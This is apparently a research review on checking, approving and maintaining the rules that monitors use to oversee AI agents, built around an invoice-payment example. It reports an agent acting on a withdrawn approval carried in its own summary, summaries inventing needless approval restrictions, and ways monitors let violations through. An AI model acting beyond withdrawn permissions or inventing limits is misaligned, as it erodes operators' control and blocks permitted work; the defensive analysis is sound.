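| Rules checked | Chance of meeting at least one wrong rule | Chance of meeting all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 71.1% | 3.3% |
| 38 | 95.5% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57.3% |
| 59 | 100% | 95.0% |

Checking 38 rules saves her less than two hours and leaves a 75% chance that at least one wrong rule goes unread. If only one rule in the book were wrong, she would need to check 57. The calculation also assumes she recognises every wrong rule she reads. If she recognises only half of them, 38 checks give her a 68% chance of finding an error.

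A small sample can still be a cheap way to reject a bad draft, but it is a poor reason to approve one.

Sampling works much better for an agent's daily output. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe an advisory chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day, of which its team reviewed 50. They judged this far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, but they don't give the number required. If 5% of the answers were bad, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one bad answer, and a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance. They may have had a stricter aim, such as estimating the error rate to within five percentage points, which takes about 380 answers. Either sample is a small part of 12,000, whereas at the same 5% error rate the manager would have to review 38 of her 60 rules for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

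### Comparing answers instead of wording

For step 4, someone who hasn't seen the draft works out what the policy requires. A model can help, provided that it receives the policy and not the code. The company then compares the answers that the two documents give for particular invoices:

| Invoice | Approval needed under the policy? | Approval needed under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,999.99 euros | No | No |
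| 5,000.00 euros | Yes | No |
| 5,000.01 euros | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the error, and the manager confirms that the policy is right. The company now has to correct both the code and the rules book. If it corrects only the book, the monitor will stop every unapproved payment of exactly 5,000 euros. Those alarms will be justified, but they will continue until an engineer fixes the agent.

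The comparison is weaker if the generator has already read the policy, because it may have written rules that hide the conflict. A company that wants the generator to use its main policy can hold back another source for the comparison, such as an audit report or its clerks' training material.

Some differences will be false alarms, as Richter and Wehrheim found with contracts for ordinary software.

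### Replays and planted faults

In step 5, the monitor applies the draft rules to saved traces that a person has already labelled. The company calculates the acceptance and rejection shares, and it should choose the pass marks before seeing the results. Paul and Nandy similarly recommend that every threshold in legal compliance checks be a declared number with a written justification, so that an auditor can dispute it.

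A high overall score can still hide a failure on a rare case, such as an unapproved payment of exactly 5,000 euros. Some cases should therefore be compulsory, so that failing any one of them blocks approval whatever the score.

Step 6 adds cases that the saved traces lack. For each number in the rules book, a tester creates one case just below it, one at it and one just above it. For each required sequence, the tester creates a case with the order reversed. The expected results have to come from the policy or from a person who knows it. If the tester takes them from the rules book, the case for 5,000 euros will pass even if the book's limit is wrong.

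The company can also plant faults in a copy of the rules to check whether its tests catch them. Once the threshold is right, someone changes "5,000 or more" back to "above 5,000" in the copy and reruns all the tests. If they still pass, none of them catches that error, and the next redraft could bring it back unnoticed. For rules written as code, a program can make such changes automatically.

For each planted violation, reviewers should check that the payment stops. In Agent Gym, the investigation agent gives every case a compliance score, stops cases that score below 60%, and classifies those at 80% or above as fully compliant. Omran and colleagues don't explain how they calculate the score. If it were the share of rule groups that a case satisfies, a payment that failed one group out of ten would score 90% and count as fully compliant, even if that group covered approvals. Their implementation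 also treats ambiguous cases as compliant, which reduces false alarms but could let violations through.

### Running the monitor without power to act

In step 7, the monitor runs on live invoices and records what it would have done, while people and existing controls make the decisions. This can reveal false alarms that didn't occur on the saved traces, such as ones caused by a new invoice format or an empty field. At 10,000 invoices a year, a month's trial covers about 830. Even if the monitor would have wrongly stopped none of them, the true false-alarm rate could be about 0.36%, or 36 invoices a year.

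A trial is much worse at finding missing or lenient rules, because the monitor records nothing when it wrongly lets a payment through. If one invoice in 500 is for exactly 5,000 euros, there is an 81% chance that at least one arrives during the month, but the faulty monitor would let it through. A person who checked 50 of the month's invoices at random would have only about a 6% chance of picking a particular one. It makes more sense to select invoices near the thresholds and have someone judge them without seeing the monitor's decision.

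After the trial, the company has to decide how much power to give the monitor. Paul and Nandy's scheme for human oversight sorts actions by how serious and reversible they are. Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, moderately risky ones go ahead but enter a queue for later review, and people review only a sample of the rest. Most payments to suppliers would belong in the first group.

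### Agent Gym's safety loop and approval tiers

Omran and colleagues designed an automatic check for rules that experts add while an agent is in use. An expert reviews a case and describes the mistake, and a model turns the description into a *correction rule*, which has conditions that code evaluates and an action that changes the agent's output. The draft rule then goes through what they call a programmatic safety loop:

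1. The program checks that the rule has the right format.
2. It tests the conditions on the case that the expert reviewed. If they don't match, the model broadens them.
3. It tests the conditions on a sample of other cases. If any of those match unintentionally, the model narrows the conditions, for example by adding a supplier's name or a range of amounts.

The loop runs up to three times, and if unintended matches still remain, the expert sees a warning. Ordinary code controls the loop, so the model can't skip a check. No rule takes effect until a person approves it. Before saving a rule, the program checks for conflicts with existing rules and makes a backup.

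The loop checks the rule's format and the cases the rule applies to, but not whether the correction is right. Omran and colleagues' claim that the loop "guarantees rule correctness before human approval" is therefore too strong, and they report no error rates to support it.

The third check could make a rule worse. Suppose the expert objects to an unapproved payment of exactly 5,000 euros to the supplier Weber, and the sample contains the same mistake with another supplier. The loop may treat the second payment as an unintended match and restrict the rule to Weber, so the rule would miss the same mistake with other suppliers. An expert should look at the other matches before the model narrows the rule.

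The loop also covers only correction rules. A rules book from the bootstrap agent doesn't go through it, even though the monitor uses the book to judge every case.

Approval in Agent Gym has two tiers. A domain expert can approve a correction rule for particular cases, though Omran and colleagues suggest that some should also need approval from a senior manager or administrator. Permanent changes to the rules book, the YAML file or the agent's logic need approval from several stakeholders. This separation is meant to prevent anyone from inserting a malicious rule or gradually changing policy without authority.

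This is a sensible division, but a narrow correction can have a large effect. A rule that marks all invoices between 5,000 and 6,000 euros as approved would change the company's policy without touching the rules book. The company should therefore assign tiers by effect, and send newly generated rules books and anything that concerns approvals, limits or bank accounts to the higher tier.

In step 8, the approvers sign off on one exact version of the rules book. Agent Gym already computes a SHA-256 hash of its rules book, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does, and uses it to decide whether a model needs to extract the rules again. The company could use the same hash to stop the monitor from loading an unapproved book.

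But the monitor depends on more than the text of the book. In Agent Gym, it applies groups of rules that a model extracted from the book, and that model could drop a condition in the process. The approved version should therefore include the extracted rules, the YAML file, any code for conditions, and the name and settings of the monitor's model. The approvers also need the test results and the date of the policy they used.

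### An automated gate for releases

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a program could make the final decision. It tested an automatic gate for new versions of a multi-agent marketing assistant, though the gate judged the assistant's behaviour and not a set of rules. The gate measured task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety, and whether answers that needed sources contained them, each against a fixed threshold. It promoted versions that met every threshold and rejected those that failed seriously on any measure. If a version failed only narrowly, engineers had to review it.

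In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 versions, rejected two and held none for review. It rejected the versions in the first two runs, where only 50% of the answers that needed sources had them, below the 80% threshold. Maiorano found that without the measure for sources, the gate would have promoted both. That result was inevitable, because their low score on this measure made them count as severe failures.

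The more informative part of the study compares the gate with people. Two evaluators and a model judge assessed 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of the responses and passed 40. Besides simple agreement, Maiorano reports Cohen's κ, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which the two agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if they judged independently, each accepting as many responses as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

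| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator and second evaluator | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| First evaluator and gate | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Second evaluator and gate | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| Model judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.132 |
| Model judge and first evaluator | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Model judge and second evaluator | 73.3% | 0.149 |

The second evaluator agreed with the gate on 63.3% of responses, but the published figures imply that the gate's verdict did not help predict the evaluator's. The evaluator rejected 2 of the 20 responses that the gate had failed and 4 of the 40 that it had passed, which is 10% of each group.

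Much of the disagreement arose because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 responses for being too slow, which nobody could tell from the text. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the reviewers catch different problems. This fits the model judge's results, which include nine rejections of responses that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off early. But the two people agreed only moderately with each other, so the study has no firm standard for deciding which judgments were right.

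One author ran the study on one internal system that had not yet launched, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. Still, a company shouldn't let a gate like this approve a rules book by itself. The measure for sources has the same weakness as a source link, because it checks whether a citation is present but not whether it supports the answer. The gate could save managers time by rejecting drafts that have missing links or fail compulsory cases.

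### What the EU AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It has no legal category called "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents meet its definition of an AI system. The duties on documentation and human oversight discussed here apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these, including systems for recruitment, education and credit checks. Others are AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

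An agent that only processes and pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but Nannini and colleagues classify a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. The invoice company would therefore need a new legal assessment if it also let its agent decide which people may buy on credit.

Paul and Nandy list the main technical duties for high-risk systems, which are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 12 requires record-keeping, and the others cover risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The links, test results and approvals from a review like the one above could help a company prepare its documentation, but a generated rules book wouldn't satisfy these duties by itself.

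Article 14 covers human oversight. Its original wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, notice when something goes wrong and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Companies that use high-risk systems must ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent to do so, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

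These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards won't automatically postpone them. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

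## Keeping the rules correct after deployment

The approvers sign off on one exact version of the rules book, but the company keeps changing its policy, its tools, the agent's code and the models behind it. A hash can confirm that nobody has altered the book since it was approved, but not whether the book still fits the policy or the agent.

### What each kind of change affects

Under the earlier definitions, whether rules are correct and complete depends only on *I*, the runs that the company would accept, and *A*, the runs that the rules allow. A change that affects only *B*, the runs that the agent can produce, therefore doesn't affect whether the rules are correct or complete.

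- Suppose the company raises its approval threshold to 7,500 euros. *I* changes, and a rule that requires approval from 5,000 euros is no longer correct, even if nobody has touched the agent or the book.
- Suppose an update renames the field `amount` to `gross_amount`. The monitor may now find no amount and let every payment through. *A* has changed, although the text of the rules is the same. A new model in the monitor can have a similar effect.
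- If an engineer rewrites part of the agent, or the company switches the agent's model, *B* changes. The prohibitions are as right or wrong as before, but the book's descriptions of the agent may now be false. A gap in the rules may also start to matter, because the new model attempts payments that the old one never tried.

A new tool allows runs that nobody considered when writing the rules. For example, if the agent gains a tool for batch transfers, the rules become incomplete that day.

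*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a paper on maintaining the instructions in agents' skills, sorts outside changes into eight kinds: web addresses, versions, configuration, migrations to a new interface, withdrawn features, data schemas, authentication and software dependencies. A program could monitor many of these, but none is a policy change, so a company that monitored all eight would still miss the new threshold.

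### A cache that depends on one file

The monitor that Omran and colleagues describe in Agent Gym can miss such changes. To save model calls, it reuses the rules that a model extracted from the book until the book's hash changes. If an engineer changes the payment date from 14 days to 30 only in the code, the hash stays the same and the monitor keeps applying the 14-day rule.

Trivial edits can also invalidate the cache. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, so the model extracts all the rules again and may word or group them differently. An edit that doesn't change the meaning could therefore alter what the monitor enforces.

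A better design would store a hash of every source behind the book, including the code, prompts, tool definitions and policy. If each rule also linked to its source, a program could list the rules whose cited lines have changed. It would still miss rules affected by changes to code they don't cite, and new behaviour that no rule covers. Omran and colleagues use a model to write transparency notes, which describe a finished agent. They leave open whether to redraft these notes after every code change, after every rule change or on a fixed schedule.

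A company could also have a model periodically compare the documents with the code. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested such an audit on his own collection of notes and scripts, which three AI agents edited daily. Outdated documentation was the largest class of failure he recorded, with 48 of 118 cases, although 35 of them were found in a single day of audits. In a copy of the collection that contained 47 known outdated statements, one run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them on average, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. The test was somewhat easy, since an earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47. Such an audit is worth running for the errors it finds, but a report of no errors is weak evidence that a rules book is current.

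### Rules that never matched the code

Some rules don't match the code even when developers first write them. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied context files such as AGENTS.md, the same kind of instruction file that Gloaguen and colleagues tested for its effect on coding agents. Developers write these files for agents, but the claims in the study are about ordinary software.

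Ghimire and Damian turned 184 rules from 115 open-source projects into checks that a program could run. Each rule limits which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The results were:

- 129 rules held from the day they were written until the end of the study.
- 51 appeared broken on the day they were written, and 50 of these still appeared broken at the end.
- Only 4 held at first and were broken later.

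Human review confirmed 33 of the 51, or 18% of all the rules. In 15 of the other 18, the check was wrong because the machine-readable version didn't match the developer's sentence or left out a stated exception. The checker also missed some real violations, including 5 in a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold, so the true share of broken rules is probably above 18%.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Some rules describe the program the team wants. One forbids a Go library in business code that already used it in 107 places. Another bans a design library that the team was "actively removing", and its uses fell from 132 to 74.

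An oversight rule may also be broken from the start and still be correct. This happens if the invoice company corrects its rules book to "5,000 euros or more" before an engineer fixes the agent. Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark which rules are goals. A rules book should mark them too and list the known exceptions, or the next redraft may wrongly change the rule to match the code.

Reviewers confirmed new rule violations in 14 of 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered. Changes with visible signs of an AI agent's help broke rules more often than others (0.29% compared with 0.16%), but the difference isn't statistically significant with so few cases. Half of the files were observed for 67 days or less, which is short for a study of how rules age.

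The study also tracked about 45,000 statements about file and folder locations. Of the 1,151 that became outdated, developers fixed 61%, usually in the same change that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Developers evidently either update a document while they are changing the code or forget about it, so a check for outdated rules should run before an engineer's change goes live.

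### AutoSpec's repair loop

Once a company knows that a rule gives wrong results, it can repair the rule by hand or let a program propose the change. *AutoSpec* does the second, starting from expert-written rules in the AgentSpec format and a set of labelled traces:

1. It applies the current rules to every trace. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule fires at any step.
2. It collects the errors, which are false alarms on safe traces and unsafe traces that the rules missed.
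3. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of conditions that separates the missed traces from the false alarms. It chooses from a fixed library of 16 to 24 conditions for each type of agent.
4. AutoSpec turns the result into possible edits. An extra condition or an exception narrows a rule, while removing a condition or adding a new rule catches more.
5. It tests each candidate on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current rules. Then it starts again, until nothing improves the score or it reaches a set limit.

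In the paper's example, the first rule flags every network call. Safe scripts that download software packages cause false alarms, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that sends out stolen credentials by another route, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for programs that read credentials and contact an outside host.

The fixed library limits what the loop can repair. If the only condition on amounts is "above 5,000 euros", no edit can catch an unapproved payment of exactly 5,000. The payment would remain on the list of unresolved errors, where an engineer could at least see that the library needs another condition. Wrong labels are more dangerous. If a clerk mistakenly marks that payment as acceptable, a correct rule that flags it will seem to raise a false alarm, and the loop may add an exception to suppress the alarm.

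*AutoSpec* reports F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for simulated household robots, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the original expert rules. It presents these as results on traces that the loop had not used. That is doubtful, because the scores match those on the traces used for learning to three decimal places. For the robots, the published error counts also imply that the test set had 52 unsafe traces, which is as many as the whole dataset contains.

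A separate experiment gives better evidence. AutoSpec learned from a random 70% of the traces and was tested on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for the code agents and 0.842 for the robots. On a test set of about 30 traces, the rules for the robots missed about one unsafe trace in nine, and one alarm in five was false.

Even these results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar cases. The unsafe code traces come from 25 categories of risk, with up to four traces in each, so a random split usually leaves similar cases on both sides. A model wrote the safe code traces and was told to avoid triggering the security conditions, which makes safe and unsafe traces easier to tell apart. A harder test would hold back whole categories of risk, or use traces recorded after the agent had received a new tool. ActGov's rules allowed far less ordinary work when Zhang and colleagues applied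 them to another benchmark, and AutoSpec's rules have not been tested that way.

In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes changes to the rules, and a program rejects any version in which two rules give opposite decisions on the same case. This check could catch the earlier conflict between a rule that lets the finance team approve invoices and one that forbids contractors to do so. The search for changes also favours those that reverse few earlier correct decisions. A new rule takes effect only after enough cases have supported it, and it loses its effect if later feedback contradicts it.

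This makes sense for rules that a model has guessed from examples. But if one invoice in 500 is for exactly 5,000 euros, it could take months to gather enough evidence for a rule about that amount. A prohibition that the finance manager has already confirmed should take effect at once. Nguyen and colleagues report the best F1 on three benchmarks, but their comparison leaves out events that no active rule covers.

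### When the agent changes its own rules

AutoSpec runs beside the agent, while *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own rules. The paper includes a rare comparison of what happened with and without human approval. The agent trades shares at live prices with simulated money. Every night it reviews its day and proposes changes to its trading strategies, which include rules about when to buy and sell.

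For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. He approved four of the six. One of the four fixed a serious error. The strategy limited a holding to less than "12", meaning 12%, but the system recorded holdings as decimals such as 0.2, so the limit could never have taken effect. The two rejected proposals had passed every automatic check, but the operator expected semiconductor shares to fall back, a view the agent didn't share.

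For the next five weeks, proposals took effect as soon as they passed the automatic checks, and all 56 passed. The checks confirmed, among other things, that nobody had changed the file since the agent drafted its proposal and that the agent wasn't giving itself more authority, but they weren't designed to test whether a change was wise.

During those weeks the agent added 19 rules on its own, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. This 58% removal rate is not an error rate because, as Zhang and Li point out, an operator may remove a rule for other reasons, such as reorganising a strategy. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night. Counting that rule once gives 8 removals out of 16.

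The median decision took 8.8 hours when approval was required. Without that requirement, the operator still reviewed the rules, but about a week later. At 10,000 invoices a year, a faulty payment rule would apply to about 220 invoices in eight days.

Some failures were unrelated to the wording of the rules. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days, so their automatic sell orders were never active, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator found the problem by checking manually. A company should therefore check regularly that its monitor has loaded and is running the approved rules, for example by sending it a harmless test case that it must stop.

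All of this comes from one system with one operator, who is also an author of the paper. No real money was at risk, and the two periods came one after the other in different markets. Zhang and Li don't claim that either arrangement is safer, but the case shows that automatic checks can pass every proposal while a person still finds reasons to object.

### Permissions that exist only in a summary

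A system that revises rules from past runs also needs accurate records of those runs. Long-running agents often replace most of their history with a summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether such summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the full record doesn't support. The tasks were artificial, and each had a list of what the agent was actually allowed to do.

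In one run, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and then withdrew his approval. The agent's summary still listed the approval as valid, with a condition attached. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it renamed the folder twice. It never did so when neutral text replaced the false sentence. Other summaries included restrictions that didn't exist, such as that the agent needed approval to publish on an internal wiki that was open to it.

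In one set of new tasks, 0.1% of summaries from one small open model contained false permissions and 1.2% contained false restrictions. For another small open model, the rates were 1.3% and 2.4%. These are probably underestimates, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a program had flagged. A human reader's judgments often differed from theirs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

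Replacing the false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined those runs after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11. For false restrictions, the main planned test found no significant effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation.

Even a low rate of false permissions in agents' summaries can introduce errors into a rules book. If 1.3% of summaries contain a false permission and a pipeline reads 200, there is a 93% chance that at least one does, assuming the errors are independent. The pipeline should label anything that appears only in an agent's summary as "inferred". The monitor should look up approvals in the company's approval system, which would also show whether an approval had been withdrawn.

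Chu also reduced the false restrictions by changing one sentence in the agents' standing instructions. Chu replaced the vague "Some actions need approval" with a sentence stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. But the new sentence is safe only if every requirement is in writing. Otherwise, an agent would have no reason to hold back, for example, the invoices that a clerk used to stop out of habit.

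### Deciding what to review again

Repeating the full review after every change could turn it into a formality, so the table shows a recommended scheme that is more selective, based on what each change affects. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

| Change | What the pipeline redrafts | What people check | New approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy or law | Rules linked to the changed passage | Those rules and their boundary cases | Yes |
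| New tool, or more power for an existing one | The tool list and a draft of rules for that tool | What the tool must never do | Yes |
| Agent's code or prompts | Rules and descriptions linked to the changed lines | Differences from the approved version | Only if a rule changes |
| Agent's model | Descriptions based on past runs | New runs, especially near the limits | Only if a rule changes |
| Data formats or settings that the monitor reads | Affected conditions | Boundary cases and planted violations | If a condition changes |
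| Monitor's model or extracted rules | Extracted rules, if the model changes | All labelled traces and compulsory cases | Yes |

The third row needs a safeguard because when a code change makes the pipeline redraft a rule, the new wording may only reflect a new bug. The company should treat the redraft as a report that it differs from the approved rule, which remains the standard. The monitor should keep using the approved rule until a person decides whether to replace it.

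*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter response to new models. It would suspend an agent whenever the provider releases a new version of the agent's model, discard the record of normal behaviour and reinstate the agent only after fresh tests. That suits the paper's monitor, which compares the agent's reasoning with a record made under the old model, but a rule about payments doesn't depend on such a record. If the company can choose when to switch, it can test the new model on a copy of the agent while the old one keeps working. Suspension makes more sense if the provider replaces the model without warning.

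A new model may also make old rules unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reran five tasks in which agents had once failed, with and without the fixes he had added since. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't return even without the fix. He concludes that people should retest their rules and remove obsolete ones. But he ran each version only three times, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

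Retiring unused rules makes sense for advice that takes up space in an agent's prompt, but less sense for a prohibition in a monitor, which uses few resources while the agent obeys it. Omran and colleagues suggest flagging correction rules that haven't matched any case for some time, so that an expert can consider removing them. If a company did the same with prohibitions, the rule against paying into an unregistered bank account would be among the first flagged, because in a good year the agent makes no such payment.

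Policy changes are the hardest to detect automatically because many begin in a meeting or an email. Each rule therefore needs a named owner in the department that sets the policy, who must request a review when the policy changes. A yearly review can catch changes the owners missed, including changes in habits that nobody wrote down.
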